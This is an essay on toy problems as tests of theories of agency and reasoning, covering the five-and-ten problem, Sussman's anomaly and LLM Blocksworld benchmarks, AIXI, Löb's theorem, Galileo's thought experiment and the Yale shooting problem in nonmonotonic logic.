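# Toy problems as tests of ideas about agency

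## What a toy problem is and why students of agency use them

An agent has to take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It wants only to get as much money as it can. It also knows its own program well enough to work out in advance which bill it will take.

Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses it as the main example of why an agent has trouble reasoning about its own actions. The agent should clearly take the ten, but some exactly specified methods of choosing take the five.

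The case is a toy problem, an invented case stripped of almost all detail so that a researcher can study one difficulty alone. Toy problems resemble the toy models used in the natural and social sciences, which Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, describe as highly idealized and extremely simple. An idealization is a knowingly false simplification, such as a frictionless surface or a computer with unlimited power. Reutlinger and colleagues draw no sharp line between toy models and other models, since simplicity and idealization come in degrees, and the same goes for toy problems. Toy problems differ from toy models mainly in that they set a task that a method can get right or wrong, while a toy model represents some phenomenon.

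Students of agency ask what it means for a system to choose, to predict itself or to pursue a goal. Real choosers, like people and trading firms, are poor test cases for these questions because they may choose badly for several reasons at once (bad information, haste, unclear goals). The five-and-ten problem removes all of these. If a method still picks the five over the ten, either the method is flawed or someone wrote the problem down wrongly, and much of the work is finding out which.

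### Benchmarks, simulations and counterexamples

Benchmarks, simulations and counterexamples can all look like toy problems on the page. The differences lie in what people do with them.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a well-known test for language models, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match exactly. A benchmark score is useful only if it tracks the phenomenon, but only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers reviewed offered evidence on whether it does. A toy problem doesn't need a score, and a single item is enough if someone can explain why a method fails on it.

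The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) cites the philosopher Stephan Hartmann's definition of a simulation as the imitation of one process by another. A weather program imitates the atmosphere, and a forecaster can compare its output with the next day's rain. Nobody can check the five-and-ten problem this way, because it doesn't imitate any particular process.

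A toy problem often refutes a claim, as a counterexample does, but researchers keep returning to it to learn which assumption made the claim look true. An ordinary counterexample, such as the number 2 for the claim that all primes are odd, has no further use once it has refuted the claim.

One case can serve in several of these roles. Blocksworld is a good example. It is an invented domain in which a planner (a program that searches for a sequence of actions) moves blocks one at a time to build towers on a table. In the early 1970s Gerald Sussman, then a doctoral student, described a case with three blocks. Block C sits on A, and B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Many planners of the time split such a goal into parts and finished one part before starting the next. If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it cannot put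 B on C without taking A off again. If it starts with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A, and then it cannot free A without taking B off again. The short solution interleaves the two goals by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

Sussman's anomaly, as it came to be known, is a counterexample to the claim that a planner can always reach two goals by finishing them one after the other without undoing its work. It is also a good toy problem, because the failure comes from one identifiable assumption and disappears when that assumption is dropped. It later became a benchmark. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2002) recall that for many years every new planner had to be shown to handle it, and that toy problems still made up most of the test sets of their day. Blocksworld was less suited to this use. Howe and Dahlman cite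 a study by Slaney and Thiébaux, who found that the best-known Blocksworld test problems were untypical of the domain because they needed only short plans and the best plans were easy to find. A problem chosen because it exposes one fault may not be representative of other problems.

Blocksworld is still in use in both roles. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used it as a benchmark, with 45 new tasks of up to 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of them and the best conventional planner solved 29. (GPT-3.5, a much older language model, solved none.)

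Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, came closer to the older use. To test whether a model works through the structure of the task or relies on what it has read about stacking blocks, they also wrote each problem as a formally equivalent puzzle about rewriting a graph, with no mention of towers or a table. In the ordinary wording, Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. In the graph wording, it began to fail occasionally at around 90 and failed consistently after 150. The model therefore kept most of its ability without the familiar words. Its failures on smaller problems in the graph wording may show some reliance on those words, though Bohnet and colleagues point out that graph puzzles are also a much rarer format.

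They then placed two goal blocks in each tower, so that work on one goal could interfere with another. The model solved about as many problems as before (roughly 58%), but its valid plans were 25–35% longer than necessary. Interfering goals also caused the difficulty Sussman found half a century earlier.

### Agents outside and inside the world

An agent, in the sense that matters here, is anything that chooses among actions for the sake of their results. The standard account of how it should choose is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

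$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a sealed envelope. It believes the envelope holds ten dollars with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4, and it values each dollar at one unit of utility. The bill's expected utility is 1 × 5 = 5. The envelope's is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the agent should take the envelope.

The recipe needs a value for every action on the list, including those the agent will not take. Those values are counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if something were different, here the agent's own behaviour. This seems harmless for the envelope, but it causes problems when the agent can work out its own choice in advance, as the agent with the two bills can.

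Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain the trouble. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pictures. He can hold the entire game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any button presses. He also doesn't need to think about himself, since he isn't in the game.

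Emmy lives in the world that she is trying to change. Her decision is part of that world, and only one of her possible actions will ever happen, so it is unclear what she is comparing when she looks for the best one. She is smaller than her world and cannot store a complete model of it. She will often be unsure of things that follow from what she already knows, because she hasn't worked them out. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. She is made of the same kind of stuff as everything around her, so the world can change her and she can change herself.

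Alexei is a dualistic agent, modelled as separate from its environment, with fixed channels for input and output. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the environment that she reasons about and acts on. Most of the theory describes agents like Alexei, although every real agent is embedded like Emmy.

The most complete theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI is an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action that leads to the most reward on the weighted total. At step *k* it chooses its action by this formula:

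$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- *q* is a computer program that stands for one way the world might work. *U* (no longer utility) is a universal computer that runs it. Feed in the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, and out come observations *o* and rewards *r*.
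- The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs whose output fits everything the agent has received so far, together with one imagined continuation up to the final step *m*.
- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, so the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) halves with each extra bit. A 10-bit program weighs 1/1024, and a 12-bit program weighs a quarter of that. The sum of these weights measures how plausible the imagined continuation is.
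- The square bracket holds the total reward from now until step *m*.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. Each sum runs over what the environment might send back, and each "max" assumes that the agent will choose its best reply when the time comes.
- "arg max" picks out the action that begins the best plan, where a plain "max" would return the amount of reward.

Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment without knowing at the start which one it is in. But AIXI itself is not computable, so no computer can run it, and none of the computable environments it considers contains it. This is no defect in a theory of Alexei, but it leaves out what makes Emmy's case hard, which is that she is part of the world she reasons about. For that reason, Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI mainly as a foil.

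### Löb's theorem

Several of the cases about self-prediction rest on a result in mathematical logic. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which one derives theorems mechanically. The logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is provable": can the system prove it? Graham Priest (2021), in the review *Inference*, recounts how Martin Löb settled the matter in 1955 by proving something more general. Take a system strong enough to express facts about its own proofs, and write □P for "the system proves P". Then:

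> If the system proves □P → P, it also proves P.

In plain words, if a formal system proves that a proof of P would make P true, then it proves P.

Priest explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, whatever the system proves is true, so "if P is provable, then P" holds for every sentence P. One would expect the system to be able to prove this for every P, but by Löb's theorem it can do so only for sentences it can prove anyway. For example, a system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1, and so would be worthless.

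Suppose a bridge inspector may sign only what follows from her rule book. She wants to sign the statement "If my rule book ever lets me certify this bridge, the bridge is safe" for a bridge she has not yet examined. An ordinary inspector could say this of any bridge. But if the rule book worked like a formal system, she could sign it only for bridges that the book already let her certify as safe. Expressing general trust in the book by signing the statement for every bridge would therefore commit her to certifying every bridge, including unsafe ones.

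The theorem matters for agents because some agents, at least in theory, choose by searching for proofs about their own actions. Such an agent may find a proof and act on it, and its action may make the proved statement true. This is how the theorem applies to the choice between the two bills.

### Confusion and deconfusion

People who work on these puzzles often describe their aim as "deconfusion". The word was popularized by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explains deconfusion as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Confusion in this sense means having concepts that break down in use. More facts may not fix it, whereas a measurement is enough for someone who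 just doesn't know the height of a mountain.

Soares's example is infinity. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, so subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. Soares remarks that even the best mathematicians of 1700 thought about infinity in this muddled way. Georg Cantor found the way out in the nineteenth century by comparing infinite collections by pairing off their members. If we add eight new items to the counting numbers and shift every old number up by eight places, each item again has its own number, so the size has not changed. But if we take infinitely many numbers away from the counting numbers, there may be none left, or eight, or infinitely many, depending on which ones we took. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no definite value, and the question about subtracting it from both sides was badly posed.

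Soares suspects that "optimization" and related words are in a similar state today, and small cases offer a way to check. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, independent researcher Alex Altair calls deconfusion the sole guiding principle of his work. He keeps a list of examples that any proposed definition must handle, including a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, biological evolution and human beings. A definition of optimization needs more work if researchers can't use it to explain how the ball differs from the human, or why the two don't differ.

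It is harder to tell when deconfusion has succeeded. Soares concedes that, for now, the evidence for it is mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations. People dispute whether it helps anyone build safer AI. But the infinity example does offer a standard, because Cantor's account explains why the old question went wrong, and anyone can learn and check it.

Toy problems about agency have to meet that standard too, and Sussman's three blocks do. They are diagnostic, meaning that one can trace the failure to a particular assumption in the method under test. Other difficulties are artefacts of the toy problem's notation or setup and are absent from whatever the problem stands for. Diagnostic failures and artefacts can look the same, because in both cases a reasonable method gives an absurd answer.

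Even when researchers correctly trace a real fault, their fix may work only in the toy problem. Paul Cohen (1995), in *Ecological Validity*, quotes the planning researcher Steve Hanks on experiments in Tileworld, a simple test world for planning agents. The agents had at most four basic actions and free, perfect information about their surroundings, and Hanks thought their planning method was feasible only because the world was so simple. He wrote that to claim more, the experimenters would have to argue that their findings still applied without those simplifications. When a result carries over to a system that nobody built to fit it, this is called transfer.

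The case of the agent with the two bills, like every other toy problem, therefore raises the questions of what makes a toy problem diagnostic and when its solution transfers.

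## How an invented case can teach anything about the world

A thought experiment is an experiment carried out only in imagination. Toy problems are similar, and they raise the same old puzzle. Nobody observes anything new while imagining a case, yet people often form a new belief by doing so, and sometimes the belief is true. Gooding (1998), in *Thought experiments*, describes the two traditional answers. Rationalists hold that thought can grasp laws of nature directly. Empiricists, who think all knowledge of the world comes from experience, reply that the thinker is drawing on earlier experience.

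### Galileo's falling stones

Much of the debate turns on one example. Aristotle held that heavier bodies fall faster than lighter ones, in proportion to their weight. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), from which Fowler, in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*, reprints the passage, Galileo has a character called Salviati refute this without dropping anything. Salviati asks what would happen if someone tied a large stone to a small one. Picha (2011), in *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment*, sets out the argument premise by premise, roughly like this:

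1. A body's natural speed of fall is proportional to its weight. (This is Aristotle's claim.)
2. So if a large stone falls at speed 8, a stone of half its weight falls at speed 4.
3. If someone ties the two together, the slow stone holds back the fast one, and the fast stone hurries the slow one along.
4. So the pair falls more slowly than 8. (From 2 and 3)
5. The pair weighs more than the large stone alone.
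6. So the pair falls faster than 8. (From 1 and 5)
7. Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other, so premise 1 is false.
8. Therefore all stones fall alike.

If speed is exactly proportional to weight, as Aristotle held, the pair should fall at 12, since it weighs one and a half times as much as the large stone. The exact number doesn't matter, because any rule on which more weight always brings more speed leads to the same contradiction.

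Step 8 is harder to justify than the rest, because refuting one rule doesn't usually establish another. Galileo limited the conclusion to bodies of the same material. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, explains why this limit matters. In an unpublished manuscript from around 1590, Galileo had already used the tied stones alongside a theory that bodies in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their density. The tied stones can't refute that theory. A dense body tied to a less dense one forms a pair of intermediate density, so under the theory the pair falls at an intermediate speed, which agrees with premise 3.

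Galileo later dropped the density theory, partly because of what he had observed. In mercury, gold sinks and copper floats, but in air, a gold ball is less than four finger-breadths ahead of a copper one after falling 100 cubits. The thinner the medium, the smaller the difference in speed, so he thought it highly probable that there would be none in a vacuum. El Skaf concludes that the tied stones rule out only total weight as a possible cause of differences in speed.

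### Arguments, insights and mental pictures

John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument with picturesque details added. Whatever it teaches about the world was already in its premises, and the reasoning only rearranges it. The details make no difference to the conclusion. Galileo's Salviati imagines tying a large stone to a small one, but he could have used a brick and a pebble. Norton says he has not yet found a scientific thought experiment that he cannot rewrite as an argument.

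He also points to pairs of thought experiments with opposite results. In one pair, a helicopter rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downwards each second at speed *v*, which produces a lift of *mv*. If we double its radius, it sweeps four times the area, and at the same rate of rotation it moves 4*m* of air. If we then halve the rate of rotation, the mass and speed of the air both halve, so the lift is 2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*, the same as before. Repeating this forever seems to give an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still produces lift. But a motionless rotor produces no lift at any size, so if we start with one and keep doubling its radius forever, we get an infinitely large rotor with no lift.

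At least one of these arguments must have a false premise or a bad step, and Norton finds the error in the first. That argument works only if endless doubling leads to a physically possible system, but lift requires a current of air, and in the limit there is none. Toy problems about agents with unlimited computing power carry a similar risk, because what holds for every finite computer may not hold for an infinite one.

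Norton treats Galileo's step 8 in the same way. The step follows if we add the hidden premise that speed depends only on weight. This is nearly true of heavy, compact bodies in air, but not in general. In *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?* (1996), Norton imagines tying a gold nugget to a parachute of thin gold leaf. The pair falls at an intermediate speed, and no contradiction follows, because a nugget as heavy as the pair would have a different shape.

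James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks that in a few special cases, including Galileo's, we perceive a law of nature with the mind's eye. He argues that we move from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's without any new observation, and that Galileo's theory isn't a truth of logic. The speed at which bodies fall might have depended on their colour, with red ones falling faster than blue ones. Tying two red stones together would then produce no contradiction, since the pair is no redder than its parts.

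Brown also doubts that rewriting a thought experiment as an argument shows that it was an argument all along. He uses a picture of a staircase made of squares, with one square in the top row, two in the next and *n* in the bottom row. A diagonal line divides the staircase into half of an *n*-by-*n* square and *n* leftover half-squares, so 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*²/2 + *n*/2. (With four rows, the sum is 8 + 2 = 10.) The textbook proof of this formula uses mathematical induction. When Brown shows the picture to audiences of mathematicians, about half say they see induction in it, and the other half insist that they don't. So even if an argument could replace the picture, it may not be what convinces people who look at it.

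Norton replies that nobody knows when this inner perception fails. Eyesight also fails, but we know that it gets worse in dim light and at a distance. I would add, in Norton's favour, that researchers who disagree about a case can argue over a premise but have no way to compare their insights.

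## The Yale shooting problem and faults that may lie in the notation

The Yale shooting problem is one of the toy problems written as arguments, with every premise in formal logic. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person. Anyone who hears the story expects the person to die, but in 1986 nobody could derive the death in the leading logics of common-sense reasoning. Researchers argued over the problem for more than a decade, even though having every premise in formal logic should have made the cause of the failure easy to find.

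### The frame problem

The story tested a remedy for an older difficulty. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out a notation, the situation calculus, in which the world is a series of situations and each action leads from one to the next. A programmer who uses it must write down what every action changes and also everything the action leaves unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. One rule gives an object's colour after it is painted, and another gives its position after it is moved. Suppose someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. The two rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they leave open whether moving it changed its colour. The programmer can add "frame axioms", such as "moving an object does not affect its colour".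 But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a world with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* of these axioms. A world with 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs nearly 100,000. The frame problem, in its technical sense, is how to avoid having to write all these axioms.

The natural solution is to assume that an action changes nothing unless there is some reason to think it does. Ordinary logic cannot accommodate such an assumption because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. People, however, give up assumptions of this kind all the time. A student who usually meets an adviser on Thursdays will expect a meeting next Thursday, but not after hearing that the adviser will be out of town. Around 1980 several researchers designed nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion.

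McCarthy's version was circumscription. The programmer marks exceptions with the word "abnormal" and then assumes that as few things are abnormal as the axioms allow. A model here is an interpretation that makes all the axioms true, in effect one complete history of what happened. A model is minimal if its set of abnormalities does not strictly contain another model's set, even if another model has fewer abnormalities. A conclusion follows by circumscription only if it holds in every minimal model. McCarthy proposed to solve the frame problem this way, replacing all the frame axioms with one general rule.

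### Load, wait, shoot

Steve Hanks, whose doubts about Tileworld came later, and Drew McDermott were both at Yale. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried McCarthy's proposal on four axioms:

1. At the start, the person is alive.
2. Whenever someone loads the gun, it is loaded afterwards.
3. Whenever someone shoots with the gun loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive.
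4. Any fact that holds before an event still holds after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

Axiom 4 replaces the frame axioms. No axiom mentions waiting, and Hanks and McDermott meant this to imply that waiting changes nothing.

We get the intended history by working forwards. The person is alive at the start, and nothing forces us to call the loading abnormal, so by axiom 4 the person is still alive after it. By axiom 2 the gun is now loaded. Nothing forces us to call the waiting abnormal either, so the person stays alive and the gun stays loaded. The gun is then fired, and by axiom 3 the person dies. The only abnormality in this history is that the shot kills the person.

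But we can also reason backward from the shot. Nothing so far requires the shot to be abnormal, so we can assume that it was normal and the person survived. Then by axiom 3, the gun was not loaded at the time of the shot. By axiom 2, it was loaded just after the loading, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. By axiom 4, the waiting was therefore abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. This history also has only one abnormality.

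| | The victim dies | The gun unloads |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends a life | the wait unloads the gun |

Both models are minimal because each has exactly one abnormality, and every history needs at least one. If the gun is still loaded when someone fires it, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. If it is no longer loaded, the wait was abnormal. Since neither model's abnormality appears in the other, circumscription doesn't favor either model. It therefore implies only that the person is either alive or dead at the end of the story.

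Ties like this were familiar. If Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, the two rules conflict over Richard Nixon, who was both, and few people would want a logic to decide whether he was a pacifist. In the gun story, however, everyone knows the answer. The conflict there also arises from only one default assumption, that things are normal, because assuming one event is normal makes another abnormal.

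Hanks and McDermott then checked whether the problem was just a quirk of circumscription. They wrote the same story in Raymond Reiter's default logic and in a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to design, and got the same two outcomes. They also replaced the situation calculus with a simplified version of McDermott's own notation for time, and the problem appeared again in all three logics. That left a feature the logics share, which is that they let us make assumptions of normality in any order, while people who hear the story make them from the earliest event to the latest. This check makes the case a good candidate for a diagnostic toy problem, because it ruled out several ways the failure could have been an artefact of a particular logic or notation.

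### Repairs and the cases that tested them

Yoav Shoham addressed the problem by building the order of time into the logic. In chronological minimization, we compare histories from the beginning and prefer those in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. The two histories of the gun agree until the wait, when the gun abnormally unloads in one of them. We discard that history and conclude that the victim dies.

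Vladimir Lifschitz reached the same answer with a form of circumscription that lets the programmer choose what to minimize first. Hanks and McDermott were not impressed. Circumscription was supposed to be one simple device that would suit every problem, but now someone had to work out the right preference for each problem and then find a complicated formula to express it. They complained that the preference justified the formula, when it should have been the other way round.

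Henry Kautz, who had built a repair of this kind, raised a more damaging objection. *The Logic of Persistence* (Kautz 1986) defines a preference for histories in which facts persist as long as possible, proves that it gives the right answer about the gun, and then describes a case where it fails. You park your car in the morning, and much later you look out of the window and it is gone. The preference implies that the car vanished in the last instant before you looked, but a thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after you parked. Kautz concluded that preferring later changes had worked for the gun only because causes come before their effects, and that a proper solution needed a theory of causation.

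Proposals kept coming, and *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989) already lists many of them. Andrew Baker added another test, the Stanford murder mystery. A person is alive, someone waits and then shoots, and the person is found dead. *Example: Yale Shooting Problem*, a tutorial at the University of Texas at Austin, includes it as an exercise in showing that the gun was loaded from the start. Postponing abnormalities does not help with the four axioms above, because the only abnormality is that the shot ended a life, and it occurs at the same moment whether the gun was loaded or empty.

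Baker (1991), in *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus*, kept ordinary circumscription but changed what it compares. In the original treatment, "the situation after the wait" could have a loaded gun in one model and an empty gun in another. Baker fixed what is true in each situation and let the models differ over which situation an action leads to. He also added an axiom that every consistent combination of facts exists as a situation, whether or not the story reaches it. Every model therefore contains a situation with a live person and a loaded gun, and shooting in that situation is abnormal. Letting the gun unload during the wait adds a second abnormality without removing the first, so that model is no longer minimal. Because Baker's method doesn't favour early or late events, it can also be used to reason backwards from an outcome to its causes.

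Other researchers did without minimization altogether. Lenhart Schubert, in *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, took up an idea that Andrew Haas had proposed in 1987. Instead of listing what each action leaves alone, we list the actions that could bring about each kind of change. For example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, then it must have put the object down or dropped it. Reiter combined such statements with the ordinary descriptions of what actions do, and got one "successor state axiom" for each property. For the loaded gun it is:

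$$Loaded(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow a = load \;\lor\; (Loaded(s) \land a \neq shoot)$$

Here *do*(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading, or the gun was loaded before and the action was not shooting. Under this axiom, unlike Hanks and McDermott's, shooting empties the gun. Waiting isn't shooting, so a loaded gun stays loaded while someone waits. Under a similar axiom for life, the person is alive after an action if and only if they were alive before it and the action was not shooting with a loaded gun.

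The victim's death now follows in ordinary logic, and so does the answer to the murder mystery. The person died, so someone shot with a loaded gun. Waiting doesn't load guns, so the gun was loaded at the start. In the stolen car problem, if theft is the only action that removes a parked car, it follows that one of the actions since the morning was a theft, but not which one. The number of frame axioms falls from almost *M* × *N* to *N*, one for each property.

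The drawback of Reiter's axioms is that whoever writes one has to vouch that it is complete. Each axiom replaces a general assumption that nothing unusual happens with a definite claim about everything that could cause a given change, and that claim may be wrong. The formula above, for example, is false of any gun that someone can unload by hand. Schubert remarks that in a world with other agents, nobody can be sure that their possessions will stay put while they consult a phone book.

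The Texas tutorial solves the gun story with CCalc, a later program that uses a language for causal rules. The tutorial declares that "loaded" and "alive" persist by themselves, and adds rules such as "load causes loaded". CCalc finds exactly two histories, one in which the gun was already loaded before the story began and one in which it wasn't, and the victim is dead at the end of both. When the user adds that the victim survives, CCalc reports a contradiction.

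### Why high probabilities are not enough

The difficulty may seem to come from using logic to handle a question of probability. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote a report on the gun case in 1987. Ronald Yager's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning via Possibility Theory* restates Pearl's version as four rules. A gun loaded at one time is typically still loaded at the next. A person alive at one time is typically still alive at the next. A person shot with a loaded gun typically dies. A person shot with an unloaded gun typically lives.

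Suppose "typically" means "with a probability of at least 99%". The four rules still don't determine whether the victim dies. Take an invented set of 10,000 occasions on which a gun was loaded and someone then waited near a living person. The gun was still loaded after the wait on 9,900 of them. Someone then pulled the trigger on all 100 occasions with an unloaded gun, but on only one with a loaded gun. Only one of the 101 people shot died, even though every rule holds: 99% of the guns stayed loaded, 9,999 of the 10,000 people lived, the one person shot with a loaded gun died, and everyone shot with an unloaded gun survived.

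These figures describe a world in which people nearly always unload a gun before they point it at someone and pull the trigger. To rule out such a world, we must also assume that whether a gun stays loaded during the wait is independent of whether someone fires it afterwards. Then at least 99% of the guns fired are loaded, at least 99% of the people shot with them die, and the victim's chance of dying is at least 98%. This assumption doesn't follow from the four probabilities. We make it because of what we believe about causes: firing a gun cannot change whether it was loaded beforehand, and the shooter didn't tamper with it.

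Pearl (1988), in *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning*, makes the same point by distinguishing between rules that predict effects from causes and rules that infer causes from effects. If Joe can recite Shakespeare, he can probably read, and so he is probably over seven years old. If Joe's father is a professor of English, Joe can again probably read, but it would be a mistake to infer that he is over seven. In the second case we predicted that Joe can read only because of his father's job, so this belief is not evidence for another cause, such as his age. The history in which the gun unloads rests on a similar mistake. We expect the person to survive because living people usually go on living, and then treat this expected survival as evidence that the gun was empty.

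Bayesian networks, which Pearl developed, guard against the mistake. They are diagrams in which arrows usually run from causes to effects and missing arrows stand for independence. But David Poole (1991), in *Representing Bayesian Networks within Probabilistic Horn Abduction*, points out that whoever draws the network must already have decided what happens when two opposed causes are both present. In this problem, the causes are a living person's tendency to stay alive and a loaded gun. The network gives the right answer because a person has put that causal knowledge into it.

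### McDermott's change of mind

While others were repairing the logics, McDermott gave up on the wider project and attacked what he called logicism in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). Jon Doyle's *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987) describes its tenets as the views that most reasoning is deduction and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. Doyle, who had designed a nonmonotonic logic with McDermott, largely agreed with the attack. McDermott had been a logicist too, and David Israel's *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987) opens with a joke about disillusioned Communists who become fiercer anti-Communists than any born conservative, though Israel granted that McDermott was too reasonable to be quite like them.

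McCarthy responded to the critique in *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a set of notes written before the critique appeared in print. He found "some real and some imaginary difficulties" in it and remained optimistic, though he allowed that the work might take a long time.

Later work on the gun story favours McCarthy. Hanks and McDermott showed that three logics, used in the obvious way, fail to give the expected answer. They also claimed that these logics are inherently incapable of representing this kind of reasoning, and Baker's solution, which uses ordinary circumscription, counts against that claim. But solving one story is weak evidence about whether most human thinking is deduction, and McDermott's doubt about that didn't depend on the story alone.

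### The dispute over method

By 1997 the field had many solutions but no agreement on how to compare them. Leora Morgenstern, who chaired a panel on the subject that continued online, complained that researchers kept producing new theories and rarely analysed the old ones. In *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation* (1997–98), Morgenstern asked what makes a theory good and what makes it last, and spoke of "the miserable state of research" in the area.

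Hayes, who had helped to pose the frame problem, gave the most radical answer. He called the frame problem and the Yale shooting problem artefacts of the situation calculus, which represents the world as a series of snapshots in which only the listed actions happen. He argued that people who work on language or industrial planning don't run into these problems because they don't use that notation. This goes too far for the Yale shooting problem, because Hanks and McDermott had reproduced the failure in another notation for time, and Kautz had stated it using only numbered instants.

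Hayes had a better argument, which doesn't depend on the notation. In Shanahan and Hayes (1998), *Research methodology*, he held that the "wrong" answer is reasonable given the axioms. They contain no information about waiting, so they leave open the possibility that waiting unloads guns. If you saw someone load a gun and take it behind a curtain for a while, and then the trigger clicked but the gun didn't fire, you would conclude that somebody had unloaded it behind the curtain. Hayes also imagined a gun with a wick that must be freshly soaked in acetone. It fits all the usual axioms, but after a long enough wait it won't fire.

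Hayes said we are sure that an ordinary gun stays loaded because we know that guns are metal, that solid objects don't evaporate or pass through walls, and that bullets don't move by themselves. We would lose that certainty if the gun were made of paper and the bullet of ice. He thought researchers should write this knowledge down instead of looking for a general principle about change that would make it unnecessary.

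Hector Geffner, a researcher on planning and causal reasoning, thought the fault was real and easy to name. Engineers reject any model of a system in which an action affects the past. According to Geffner, minimizing abnormality breaks this rule. Given only the loading and the wait, we believe the gun is loaded, but once we add the shot, we no longer believe it was loaded beforehand.

Hayes replied that new events often change our beliefs about the past, and rightly so, but his examples don't refute Geffner's diagnosis. If you find a hot cup of coffee in an empty house, you infer that someone was there a short time ago. The hot coffee is an observed effect, and so is the click of the gun from behind the curtain. In the Yale story, nobody observes whether the person survives. We learn only that someone pulled the trigger, which is no evidence that the gun was empty. Even Hayes's acetone gun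 doesn't justify the logics' results. With such a gun, we should be unsure whether it is loaded before we hear of any shot, whereas under the logics we are sure at first and then become unsure for no good reason.

Murray Shanahan, who worked on logic for robots, distinguished the story from the technical difficulty it exposed. He argued that a solution to the frame problem has to be able to handle the story, which several early attempts couldn't do. Hayes replied that "the story" could mean either the usual axioms or real guns and bullets, and that only the second is a fair test.

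Much of this disagreement comes from a difference in purpose that Poole described at the start of the panel. Some researchers want a modelling language, in which a person who already understands a situation writes it down according to fixed conventions. One convention can be that an action has only the effects listed, so anyone describing an acetone gun has to mention the acetone. Other researchers want a store of common-sense facts from which a machine can draw sensible conclusions however the facts are written. If those facts don't include the effects of waiting, that information is simply missing, and Hayes is right to be cautious. The Texas tutorial plainly uses a modelling language. It defines "wait" as neither loading nor shooting, which supplies some of the information that Hayes found missing.

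Shanahan also proposed testing the logic without appeals to intuition, by using it to control a robot and seeing whether the robot does what it should. Hayes admired the work but doubted the test, since a robot may fail because of its sensors or architecture, and its builders may improve it without changing the logic.

Erik Sandewall, a computer scientist at Linköping in Sweden, objected to judging logics by examples, where researchers accept a logic until someone finds a story it gets wrong, then look for one that handles that story too. His book *Features and Fluents* (1994) instead starts with an exact mathematical description of a kind of world, such as one in which only actions change anything. This description determines which histories are correct for any story. A researcher can then prove for which class of stories a logic selects exactly those histories, and repeat the analysis for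 more complex worlds, such as those with simultaneous actions or indirect effects.

On this view, the stolen car example shows a limit of chronological minimization and is not necessarily a reason to reject it. Sandewall noted that some methods work for predicting what will happen but fail for working out what must have happened. A proof can establish such a limit for every story in a class, which no collection of example stories can do.

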